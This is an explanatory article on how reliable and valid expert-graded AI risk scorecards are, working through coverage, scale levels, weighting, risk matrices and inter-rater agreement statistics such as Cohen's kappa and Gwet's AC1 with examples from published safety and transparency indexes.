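# Testing whether expert-scored AI risk rubrics are reliable and valid when few incidents exist to check them against

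## What AI risk rubrics score, and why outcomes rarely test them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an overall grade of C+ (2.66 on a scale where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0). None of the other eight companies did better, and three failed. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It collected evidence about each company up to 3 June 2026, passed it to seven AI researchers and governance experts, and averaged their grades.

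Many public judgments about AI risk come from experts who read evidence about a company, a system or a type of harm and grade it against a written rubric. A reader might take a C+ for Anthropic to mean that the company manages risk better than its rivals, that it manages risk tolerably well, or that its products are safe. These are different claims, and the natural way to test any of them would be to wait and see whether companies with low grades cause more harm, but serious incidents are few and the record of them is patchy. Psychologists and educational testers met a similar problem long ago, because nobody can observe anxiety or mathematical ability directly, and many of the tools for judging AI risk scores come from their work.

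### The parts of a rubric

A rubric is a written scoring scheme. Its criteria are the separate qualities that a rater judges, and each criterion has a scale made up of levels. A level description states what evidence earns that level. For example, one criterion might be outside testing of new models, with levels from 0 to 3, where a 2 requires that an independent group tested the model before release. Aggregation is the rule for combining the scores, often with weights that set how much each criterion counts. The usual rule is a weighted average, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the scores, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1. A scorecard is a set of rubric scores for several companies or systems, published together.

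The index has 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, governance, and existential safety, which concerns catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers grade each domain as a whole and decide how much weight to give each indicator. They grade against absolute standards, so a company's grade does not depend on how other companies perform.

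The method of combining domain grades can affect a company's overall grade as much as the domain grades themselves. Anthropic's range from a B+ for information sharing to a D+ for existential safety, and averaging lets the higher grades offset the lower ones. If each company instead received its lowest domain grade, Anthropic would get a D+, the same as OpenAI. The cutoffs between letter grades also matter. The published figures fit a rule under which a company earns a letter grade only if its average reaches that grade's full value, which would leave Anthropic 0.04 short of a B-.

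Experts use rubrics to score a company's practices, its written safety framework, or a harm. Practices are what the company does, such as running tests, installing safeguards and protecting whistleblowers. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's index grades frameworks as one of its six domains, but a good grade there doesn't guarantee good conduct. The institute found that reassuring public messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what the companies did commercially and in legislative debates, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

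Scores for a harm describe events rather than organisations. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the safety engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Their example is the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, where officials place threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact categories. Touzet and colleagues also warn against treating a test of a model's capabilities as a measure of risk. A capability is a source of risk, and how much harm follows depends on who uses it, against what target, and by what route. A company grade measures risk even less directly, because it rates precautions and is not expressed in any unit of harm.

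### Reliability and validity

A rubric's construct is the unobserved quality it is meant to measure. For the C+, that is something like the adequacy of a company's risk management. Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when raters, occasions or items change. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, expresses it as the variance that comes from real differences between the things under test, divided by the total variance in the scores. If half the variance in a set of safety grades came from real differences between the companies and half from the reviewers' habits and the choice of indicators, reliability would be 0.5.

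A rubric can be reliable without being valid. Suppose one graded safety frameworks by their number of pages. Any two raters would agree, and the same rater would give the same grade a year later, but a company could raise its grade by adding an appendix that did nothing for safety. Validity does require some reliability, because a grade that depends mostly on who gave it cannot measure much about the company.

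Criterion validity, the older of two senses of validity used here, is the degree to which a score predicts or matches an independently measured outcome. In the standard study that Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the investigator gives a test, obtains a separate measure of the outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation. For AI companies, the investigator would grade each company now, record the harm its systems cause over the next few years, and compare the grades with that record, which is the ground truth.

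Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea for cases in which no available outcome is good enough to serve as the standard. In one of their examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but a psychologist needs more evidence to call it a test of anxiety proneness. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes it hard to argue that the test really measures academic ambition. Similarly, a grade for risk management should correlate with, say, how quickly a company repairs flaws that outsiders report, but not with the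 size of its publicity department.

The outcome measure may be no better than the test it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a pencil-and-paper sign of rigidity against a psychiatrist's opinion, then learning that the psychiatrist called one patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A count of AI incidents deserves the same suspicion, even though it looks more objective than an expert's grade, because somebody had to notice each incident, decide that AI had caused it and write it down.

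A measure can also become more reliable than the crude standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Then observers found that they agreed with each other on the readings, that melting points came out nearly the same each time, and eventually that a physical theory explained why mercury expands. Nobody now checks a thermometer by touch. AI risk scores might develop in the same way, but so far they have nothing as steady as a melting point to be checked against.

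AI risk rubrics also lack a settled theory. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct can't be publicly validated unless its users accept substantially the same account of it. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus about the most capable general-purpose systems. Someone worried mainly about fraud and someone worried mainly about losing control of AI could see the same C+ and the same evidence for it, and reasonably disagree about whether the grade measures safety.

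### Validation as an argument for a stated use

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* applied this principle to every kind of score, including ratings by judges and measures of institutions. Messick argues that the meaning someone gives to a score and the action they base on it both need support. He names two threats to the validity of any assessment. It may leave out important parts of the construct (underrepresentation), or something unrelated to the construct may raise or lower the scores (irrelevant variance).

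The index probably contains a case of irrelevant variance. Three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have published no safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute remarks that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. This is a flaw if the index is meant to measure a company's own effort, but not if it is meant to measure how well the risk is controlled, whether by the company or anyone else. Messick admits that the line between relevant and irrelevant variance is contentious, and he draws it according to what the score is claimed to measure.

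The Future of Life Institute coaches companies by publishing advice on how each can improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Cronbach and Meehl point out that when coaching raises test results but not performance in school, the test is a poor measure of ability. If a company follows the advice and climbs from a D to a C, the new grade alone doesn't show whether the company has become safer or has learned what the reviewers look for.

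Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as evaluating a proposed interpretation and use of scores. An evaluator writes out the assumptions between the score and the decision, then looks for the weakest, because strong evidence for one assumption does not make up for weak evidence for another. Messick describes how Kane did this for a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and counts seven assumptions. Someone who wants to buy from Anthropic because of its C+ would be assuming, roughly, that the reviewers applied the standards in the same way, that other competent reviewers would have given about the same grades, that the available evidence reflects what happens inside the company, that the kinds of practices that earn good grades reduce harm, and that they reduce the harms this buyer cares about.

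Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the term "validity" should not cover both support for what a score means and support for using it, because he considers them incompatible concerns. The disagreement is largely about vocabulary, and either way, a person who has shown what a grade measures still has to defend how they use it.

Stanford AIMS Lab uses a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high as its example of an instrument that is reliable but not accurate. A nurse using it could still rank patients correctly by temperature, but would diagnose fever in a healthy one. Similarly, if every reviewer scored every AI company too generously by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but an unsafe company could be declared safe. For the ranking to be correct, the errors must affect all companies alike, and the gaps between companies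 must exceed the noise.

Declaring a company safe requires much more than ranking it against others. The scores have to correspond to actual levels of danger. If graders are equally generous to every company, the ranking is unaffected, but the declaration may be wrong. The criteria have to cover every serious route to harm, and averaging them is suspect because excellent transparency does not compensate for a missing safeguard. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which agreement among graders cannot settle. Ziosi and colleagues, like risk management standards, separate this decision from the analysis of how likely and how severe the harm is. Anthropic's first place in the index is therefore consistent with its D+ for existential safety.

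### Why ground truth is scarce

Severe events are so rare that most companies will go a few years without one, whatever their grades, and a handful of cases is too few to show whether companies that avoided a catastrophe were careful or lucky. Waiting for more cases does not help much, because what the experts graded keeps changing. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If a disaster happened in 2029, it would be unclear which edition's grades to test against it.

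Less serious incidents are reported unevenly, partly because a company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds ends up with more incidents on its public record. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use of its systems among the company's achievements. The incidents in those reports could also be counted against OpenAI, while a rival that never looked for misuse would have none to count.

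Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often incidents occur relative to use. Road safety analysts calculate a rate by dividing crashes by miles driven. For AI, the equivalent of miles would be the number of uses, weighted by how much could go wrong in each, but outsiders seldom have that figure. Ten incidents at a company with a billion users is a very different record from ten at a company with a million. Touzet and colleagues list missing historical data and the gap between what developers and outsiders know among the main sources of uncertainty about AI risk.

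A harm rarely has a single responsible party. It may involve a model from one firm, an application from a second, a customer who switched off a safeguard and a criminal who exploited the result. In the index, the review panel criticised Anthropic over military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that caused mass civilian deaths. Even if the report is right, someone would have to divide responsibility between the developer, any contractors and the armed force that carried out the strike before the deaths could be used as evidence for or against a safety grade. Shared causes also reduce the amount of independent evidence. If one weakness affects five companies' models at once, the five incidents that follow are closer to one observation than to five.

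Finally, good precautions remove the evidence that they were needed. If a developer finds a dangerous capability in testing and holds the model back, no incident occurs, but none would have occurred if the model had been harmless either, so an outcome study can't distinguish the two cases. Better grades can even go with more harm, because companies with the most dangerous models may take the most precautions, earn the best grades, and still cause more harm than a careless company whose models can do very little.

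Messick allowed for such situations. Where small samples or contaminated outcome measures rule out criterion studies, he wrote, other evidence has to carry more of the weight, and the case for using the score has to be compelling without them. For AI risk scores, that leaves the following kinds of evidence, the last of them a remnant of the outcome test itself:

- Inspection of the rubric: do the criteria cover the construct, and can a rater tell one level from the next?
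- Agreement between raters: would other experts with the same evidence have given about the same score?
- Anchoring vignettes, short fictional cases that every rater scores: does a 3 from one expert mean what a 3 from another means?
- Paired comparisons, in which experts say only which of two items has more of a quality: does the resulting order match the rubric's?
- Seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not: how accurate is the expert where someone can check?
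- Structured panels: how do scores change once experts have seen each other's estimates and reasons?
- Comparison of rival scorecards: do separate instruments for the same construct put the same companies in the same places?
- The incident record: do the few known outcomes contradict the scores?

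## Inspecting the rubric: coverage, scale levels and weights

Anyone can inspect a rubric before experts use it. They may find that a serious harm has no criterion, that two adjacent scale levels mean nearly the same thing, or that a weight determines the ranking but nobody has justified it. Inspection can't show that the eventual scores are right, but even careful raters can't make up for a rubric that omits half of what it is meant to measure.

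### How three scorecards work

The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators, spread unevenly over six domains. Information sharing has ten, current harms nine and risk assessment six, while safety frameworks, existential safety and governance have four each. Reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit, so only the domain grades are used to calculate the overall grade. The Future of Life Institute averages the domain grades across reviewers, not all of whom grade every domain, and then across the six domains.

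SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scores only the safety frameworks that companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for instance, a company must state in its framework the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Raters then choose one of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). The Future of Life Institute uses the same four dimensions as the indicators in its safety frameworks domain and draws on SaferAI's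 evidence there, but its own reviewers do the grading.

The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness. It has 100 yes/no questions on what a developer discloses about its foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products can run. Thirty-four questions cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Each satisfactory disclosure earns a point. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

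The earlier *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to make them more concrete. One criterion is credibility, meaning how likely the framework would be to keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. That is close to what most readers of a scorecard want to know, but it is very hard to judge. Stelling and colleagues object that such high-level criteria leave open which practices would satisfy them. Their own checklists are easier to apply but cover less.

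### Coverage

The content validity index measures how far experts accept the contents of a rubric. Each expert accepts or rejects each item, usually on whether it is relevant to the construct. If n of N experts accept item i, its index is

I-CVI = n / N,

and the index for a whole scale of k items is the average of the item values,

S-CVI/Ave = (1/k) × (I-CVI₁ + I-CVI₂ + … + I-CVIₖ).

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) use a rubric for judging how chatbots respond to people in suicidal crisis. It has five levels for the user's risk, three for how well the chatbot recognises that risk, and 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour, nine harmful and seven protective. Six experts said whether they agreed with each definition. The paper follows the convention that an item needs a score of at least 0.80 and a scale at least 0.90.

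With six raters, an item passes with one objection (5/6 = 0.83) but fails with two. The "early signs" level, between no risk and suicidal thoughts, failed because only four raters (66.7%) agreed with it. The definition of one harmful behaviour, substituting for professional care, failed for the same reason. All three parts of the rubric passed overall, but the part on user risk passed with exactly 0.90 (27 of 30 possible agreements), and one more objection would have lowered it to 0.87.

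A disputed level can change a chatbot's final score. Liao and colleagues count a chatbot as recognising the risk in a conversation if it does so in at least 60% of the turns where risk is present. Suppose a user voices suicidal thoughts in ten turns and the chatbot recognises the risk in seven of them. It passes with 70%. Now suppose the user sent five vaguer messages beforehand, which the chatbot missed. If those count as early signs, and early signs count as risk, the chatbot recognised the risk in seven of 15 turns, or 47%, and it fails. Liao and colleagues revised the rubric after hearing from the experts.

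The index is a weak test, though. If all six experts accept an item, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts who would accept it runs from about 61% to 100%. The result also depends on who the experts are. Of the five raters whom Liao and colleagues name, one is listed as a counselling psychologist and three as members of a computer society's AI ethics group, although practitioners from suicide-prevention services reviewed the work separately. The index also covers only the items on the list, so six experts could accept every definition in a rubric that omits an entire category of harm. A proper check would include asking them what is missing.

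Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the biggest gap in SaferAI's ratings, which is that their criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn credit for defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities even if it set them too high to catch anything before release. It could also earn credit for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor without the expertise or independence to do the job. The level descriptions make this limit less clear. To earn 75%, an approach must show expertise, and to earn 90% it must appear robust and mature, which sounds a lot like quality. A reader who sees only the final percentage could easily mistake it for a measure of how well a company manages risk.

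SaferAI also ignores everything outside a company's framework. Its first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents, but Stelling and colleagues dropped the other documents because large companies publish more and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and never repeated. This makes the comparison fairer but narrows the construct. A company with strong internal practices and a sketchy framework will score too low, and one that breaks its promises will score too high. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as having broken a promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

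The Future of Life Institute's index covers more, but only what outsiders can see. It does not assess how much companies spend protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, because companies rarely disclose it. A rubric with this gap could give a good grade to a company whose most dangerous model is easy to steal. The index may also include too much. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company completed the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could be open about its risks and still oppose the ban, in which case this indicator measures agreement with a policy rather than information sharing.

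### What the transparency index counts

Critics have made a similar complaint about the Foundation Model Transparency Index. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and releases open models, responded to the first edition in 2023 with an essay titled *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Wan and colleagues have since rewritten the indicators, but critics still have some grounds for complaint. Several indicators concern what a company does rather than what it reveals, such as whether it releases the model's weights openly, runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find flaws, or has a body that reviews important issues before release. As these indicators are defined, a developer that openly answers no earns no points, even though it has been transparent. Other indicators cover the five largest business customers or the monthly users of the five largest products,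 and a research group that sells nothing has little to report on these.

A company's score also depends on how much it cooperates with the people who run the index. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit transparency reports and searched for the information themselves for the six that did not. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and the researchers conclude that effort accounts for a good part of the scores. Effort belongs in the score if transparency means willingness to answer questions, but if it means how much the public can find out, a company that published everything in scattered places could wrongly lose points for not submitting a report.

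The rewriting makes the index's scores harder to compare across years. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. But they also changed the questions and the list of companies. Only one of the old questions on a model's impact remains, and seven questions on monitoring after release are new. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. To find out how much of the 17-point drop comes from the companies and how much from the new questions, someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 questions.

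### Levels and the numbers attached to them

A level description has to let two people with the same evidence choose the same level. In SaferAI's rubric, a criterion scores 25% if a framework has "partially addressed" it and 50% if the framework has "moderately addressed" it. Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary is not always sharp. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can at least see where they would have drawn the boundary differently.

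Alaga and colleagues expected trouble with the middle of their scale as well. This may be partly because each of their six grades combines three judgments: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. If a framework satisfies most of a criterion with very little effort, it isn't clear which grade fits.

Even if everyone agreed on the levels, someone would still have to assign numbers to them. SaferAI spaces its levels closely at the ends and widely in the middle to separate absence from minimal presence. That is a sensible reason to have a level between nothing and "partially addressed", but it doesn't show that the step from 25 to 50 is worth two and a half times the step from 0 to 10. Averages depend on such ratios. For example, if one company scores 75, 0 and 0 on three equally weighted criteria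 and another scores 25, 25 and 10, the first has the higher average, 25 to 20. If the seven levels were evenly spaced from 0 to 100, the averages for the same judgments would be 22 and 28, and the second company would rank higher. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company has done a third of what it should.

The problem grows when one scale has to cover different kinds of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how severe 24 kinds of AI risk were likely to be over five years. Theirs was a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The severity scale has five levels, and each level has an anchor, a concrete description, for each of ten kinds of harm. Whatever shares a level counts as equally severe, so the anchors imply exchange rates, which anyone can work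 out from the study's supplement:

| Level | Casualties | Financial loss | Implied loss per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | about $1 million at both ends |
| 4, severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | $10,000 at the upper end |
| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | $100,000 at the lower end |

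The implied rate falls by a factor of 100 between the third level and the top of the fourth, then rises tenfold. As a result, a $150 billion financial loss that killed nobody would count as catastrophic, while an event that killed half a million people would count only as severe. The privacy anchors are stranger still, because they put a breach that exposes two million people's data at the same level as half a million deaths.

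Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which implies $10 million per death. Both groups chose the same sum of money but differ a hundredfold on the number of deaths they pair with it. Alaga and colleagues call their threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Saeri and colleagues say that their own anchors may not be equivalent. For example, Saeri and colleagues put an authoritarian regime that could never be removed on their top level, but suggest that its severity might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million. They had six experts think aloud while trying out the scale, and they argue that agreeing on proper anchors would take a separate Delphi study.

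The pilot also left a gap in the scale. Saeri and colleagues raised the bottom of the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion because estimates already put some yearly losses above $10 billion. They did not extend the level below, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level.

Such faults make it hard to know what experts meant when they gave a risk some chance of being catastrophic. One may have imagined a million deaths, and another a market crash. Two experts with the same expectations could also give different answers if they looked at different columns. A fairly simple remedy is to elicit deaths and financial losses separately and let readers decide how to weigh one against the other.

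### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Many organisations score risks with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity levels like the one in the United Kingdom's National Risk Register. They often multiply the two level numbers into a single score. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the standard objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The level numbers are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not distances, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much.

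Suppose likelihood level 2 means a 1 to 10% chance, level 4 means a 50 to 90% chance, and severity follows the financial column above. Risk A has a 60% chance of causing a $50 million loss, so it scores 4 × 3 = 12. Risk B has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10. The matrix ranks A above B, but B's expected loss is $5 billion, more than 160 times A's $30 million.

Cox showed that a matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different size. In the table above, losses of $200 million and $9 billion are both on level 4. He found that the errors are worst when frequent harms are mild and severe ones are rare, in which case a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. AI risks probably fit that pattern, ranging from everyday scams to engineered pandemics.

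Adding the levels is sometimes better than multiplying them. If each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase, the sum of the levels ranks risks roughly by expected loss, but their product may not. This is because log(p × s) = log p + log s, where p is the probability of the loss and s is its size.

Saeri and colleagues avoid the matrix. Each expert spreads 100 percentage points over the five severity levels, which keeps a small chance of disaster visible. But they also report a mean severity out of 5, which can again obscure that chance. A risk that is certain to reach level 4 has a mean of 4 and an expected financial loss of at most $10 billion. A risk with even odds of levels 1 and 5 has a lower mean, 3, but an expected loss of at least $50 billion. In the study's results, dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics between AI developers have the same mean severity, 3.49,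 but the experts' average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

### Weights

SaferAI publishes each company's score on its four dimensions, so anyone can test how much the ranking depends on weighting them equally. The scores below come from Stelling and colleagues, who assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company. The last two columns show the results if governance is given no weight and if risk treatment is given double weight.

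| Company | Equal weights | Without governance | Double risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 19.7 | 24.2 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3 | 23.3 | 21.6 |

Removing governance from the rubric puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic and drops G42 from third to fifth. Anthropic also loses the lead if governance's weight falls from its current 25% to about 19% or less and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Doubling the weight of risk treatment puts Google DeepMind above Meta, but by so little that rounding in the published scores could explain it.

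Either change could be defended. Governance could deserve more weight because a promise means little without anyone to enforce it, or less because a company can copy committees and audit rules from other industries without having a single effective safeguard. Stelling and colleagues set the weights by their own assessment of importance, and there are too few recorded incidents to tell which view is right.

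Weighting categories equally doesn't give them equal influence, either. Across the twelve companies, governance scores range from 7 to 49%, but risk analysis scores range only from 5 to 28%, so governance contributes more to the differences in overall scores.

Some of the ranking holds under any weights. OpenAI scores higher than both Google DeepMind and Meta on all four dimensions, so no weighting could put either of them ahead. On any scorecard, when one company leads another on every dimension, readers can ignore disputes about the weights, though not doubts about the scores themselves. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI leads the other on all four dimensions, so their order may depend on the weights.

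The transparency index weights topics implicitly, because each topic counts for as many points as it has questions. How developers acquire data is worth 12 points, and the risks of the model are worth five. Disclosing how much water the final training run used counts as much as naming the outside parties that evaluated the model's risks. These weights may be fine for an index of openness, but they would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted to use the scores as a guide to safety.

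To show why high grades should not simply offset low ones, Alaga and colleagues give the example of a framework with an A on five criteria and an F on credibility and robustness. Such a framework would be easy to follow, open to scrutiny and probably useless. With equal weights its average is 2.86 out of 4, which would be a B- in the AI Safety Index and better than any company's overall grade there. For this reason they advise against a single overall grade. In case someone wants one anyway, they suggest multiplying weighted scores for their three categories (effectiveness, adherence and assurance):

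(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

Multiplying the category scores makes the total zero if any category scores zero, as it should. But the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ then don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, one has to raise its score to a higher power.

There is a good case for letting the Future of Life Institute's reviewers choose their own weights within a domain. A fixed weight might give watermarking, say, a ninth of the grade for current harms even in a year when a company's chatbot had contributed to several deaths. But when reviewers choose their own weights, two of them can agree on every piece of evidence and still give very different grades. Suppose both think a company deserves an A (4.0) for its results on safety benchmarks and a D (1.0) for its record of incidents.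 A reviewer who puts 80% of the weight on benchmarks gives the company 3.4, a B+, while one who puts 80% on incidents gives it 1.6, a D+. The first reviewer is roughly measuring how the model behaves in tests and the second what has happened in the world, so the average of their grades, 2.5, doesn't measure either one.

The weights may have differed between companies. The 2026 edition added military use of AI as an indicator of current harms. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defence work, but that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, so the indicator may have lowered only Anthropic's grade.

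If each reviewer recorded the weights they used for each letter grade, the institute could recalculate every grade with the same weights and see how much of the disagreement disappears. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider who sees a C cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on it, disagreed about the evidence, or agreed about the evidence but weighted it differently.

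## Agreement statistics and what each one measures

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes/no indicators and, unlike the Future of Life Institute, published how often its scorers agreed. Two researchers independently answered each of the 1,000 questions, then settled their differences by discussion. Their first answers matched 85.2% of the time, but two people who never looked at the evidence would also have agreed on many of the questions. Chance-corrected statistics subtract this chance agreement, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it.

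### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two researchers had answered at random, while still saying yes as often as they really did. The average company scored 37 out of 100, so assume that each researcher said yes 37% of the time. Both would then say yes to 0.37 × 0.37 = 13.7% of the questions and no to 0.63 × 0.63 = 39.7%, so they would agree on 53.4% by chance. In reality they agreed on 85.2%, which is 31.8 points better than chance out of a possible 46.6. Cohen's kappa is the ratio of those two numbers. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

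κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.852 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) ≈ 0.68.

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. If two raters say yes at rates p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The 0.68 is approximate because it uses the share of yeses in the final scores (37%), not in the researchers' first answers. Bommasani and colleagues, who had the first answers, report a kappa of 0.67. The first answers probably contained slightly fewer yeses, because some disagreements arose when one researcher overlooked relevant information, and because eight companies later contested their scores, which rose by 1.25 points on average.

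The same method gives estimates for later editions. In 2025, Wan and colleagues had 138 disagreements in 1,300 judgments. Using the final average of 40.7% yeses, chance agreement is 51.7% and kappa is about 0.78. But scores rose by 9.7 points on average after companies responded, so the final average is a poor guide to the first answers. If about 31% of the first answers were yes, chance agreement was 57.2% and kappa about 0.75, which is the better estimate. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the final average of 58 gives a kappa of about 0.70, and a yes rate ten points lower would hardly change it.

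| Edition | Judgments | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (approximation) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | about 0.75 (approximation) |

Clearer questions probably improved agreement more than better-organised evidence did, though the set of companies also changed. In 2024, companies began submitting reports that addressed each indicator in turn, which should have made it harder for scorers to miss something, but raw agreement barely changed. It rose in 2025, after the team had rewritten most of the indicators to be more specific.

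All these scorers belonged to the team that runs the index and knew what each indicator was supposed to mean. Outsiders with only the written definitions might agree less. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues suggested that future editions might use outside scorers, but team members did the scoring again in 2025.

Two scorers can also agree and both be wrong. In 2025 Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search separately for information on the six companies that submitted no report. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team added it to the reports before scoring. Otherwise two researchers reading the same incomplete report could both have answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes", and their shared error would have counted as agreement in kappa.

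### When nearly every answer is the same

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, even when the rate of agreement stays the same. Suppose that in 2023 the researchers agreed on 85.2% of the indicators for every company. For Meta, which scored 54, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa would be 0.70. For Amazon, which scored 12, chance agreement would be 79% and kappa would be 0.30.

In more extreme cases kappa collapses. Imagine two raters who check 100 safety frameworks for a rare feature, such as a promise to stop training a model if it crosses some threshold:

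| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 1 | 5 |
| First rater: no | 5 | 89 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 frameworks, and each says yes to six. The agreement expected by chance is therefore pₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872, and κ = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11. If each had said yes to half of the frameworks, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *ragR* (2026) explains that kappa is 0 if only one rater gives the same answer throughout, and undefined if both raters give the same answer throughout, since the formula then divides zero by zero. In 2023 no company scored on 18 of the transparency index's 100 indicators, so a separate kappa for any of those would have been close to meaningless.

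The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes/no answers,

pₑ = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of yeses. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on difficult cases, and that difficult cases are few when nearly all the answers are the same. By this formula chance agreement is highest, at 0.5, when yes and no are equally common, and it shrinks as one answer becomes dominant. For the 100 frameworks it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) ≈ 0.89.

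Kappa (0.11) and AC1 (0.89) differ so much because they suit different purposes. At least one rater found the promise in 11 frameworks, but both found it in only one. Anyone who wants to know which companies have made the promise would learn very little from these raters, and the low kappa correctly reflects this. AC1 is high because both raters said no on the other 89 frameworks. That agreement may be all a user needs if the noes matter most, but in AI risk the rare answer is often the important one.

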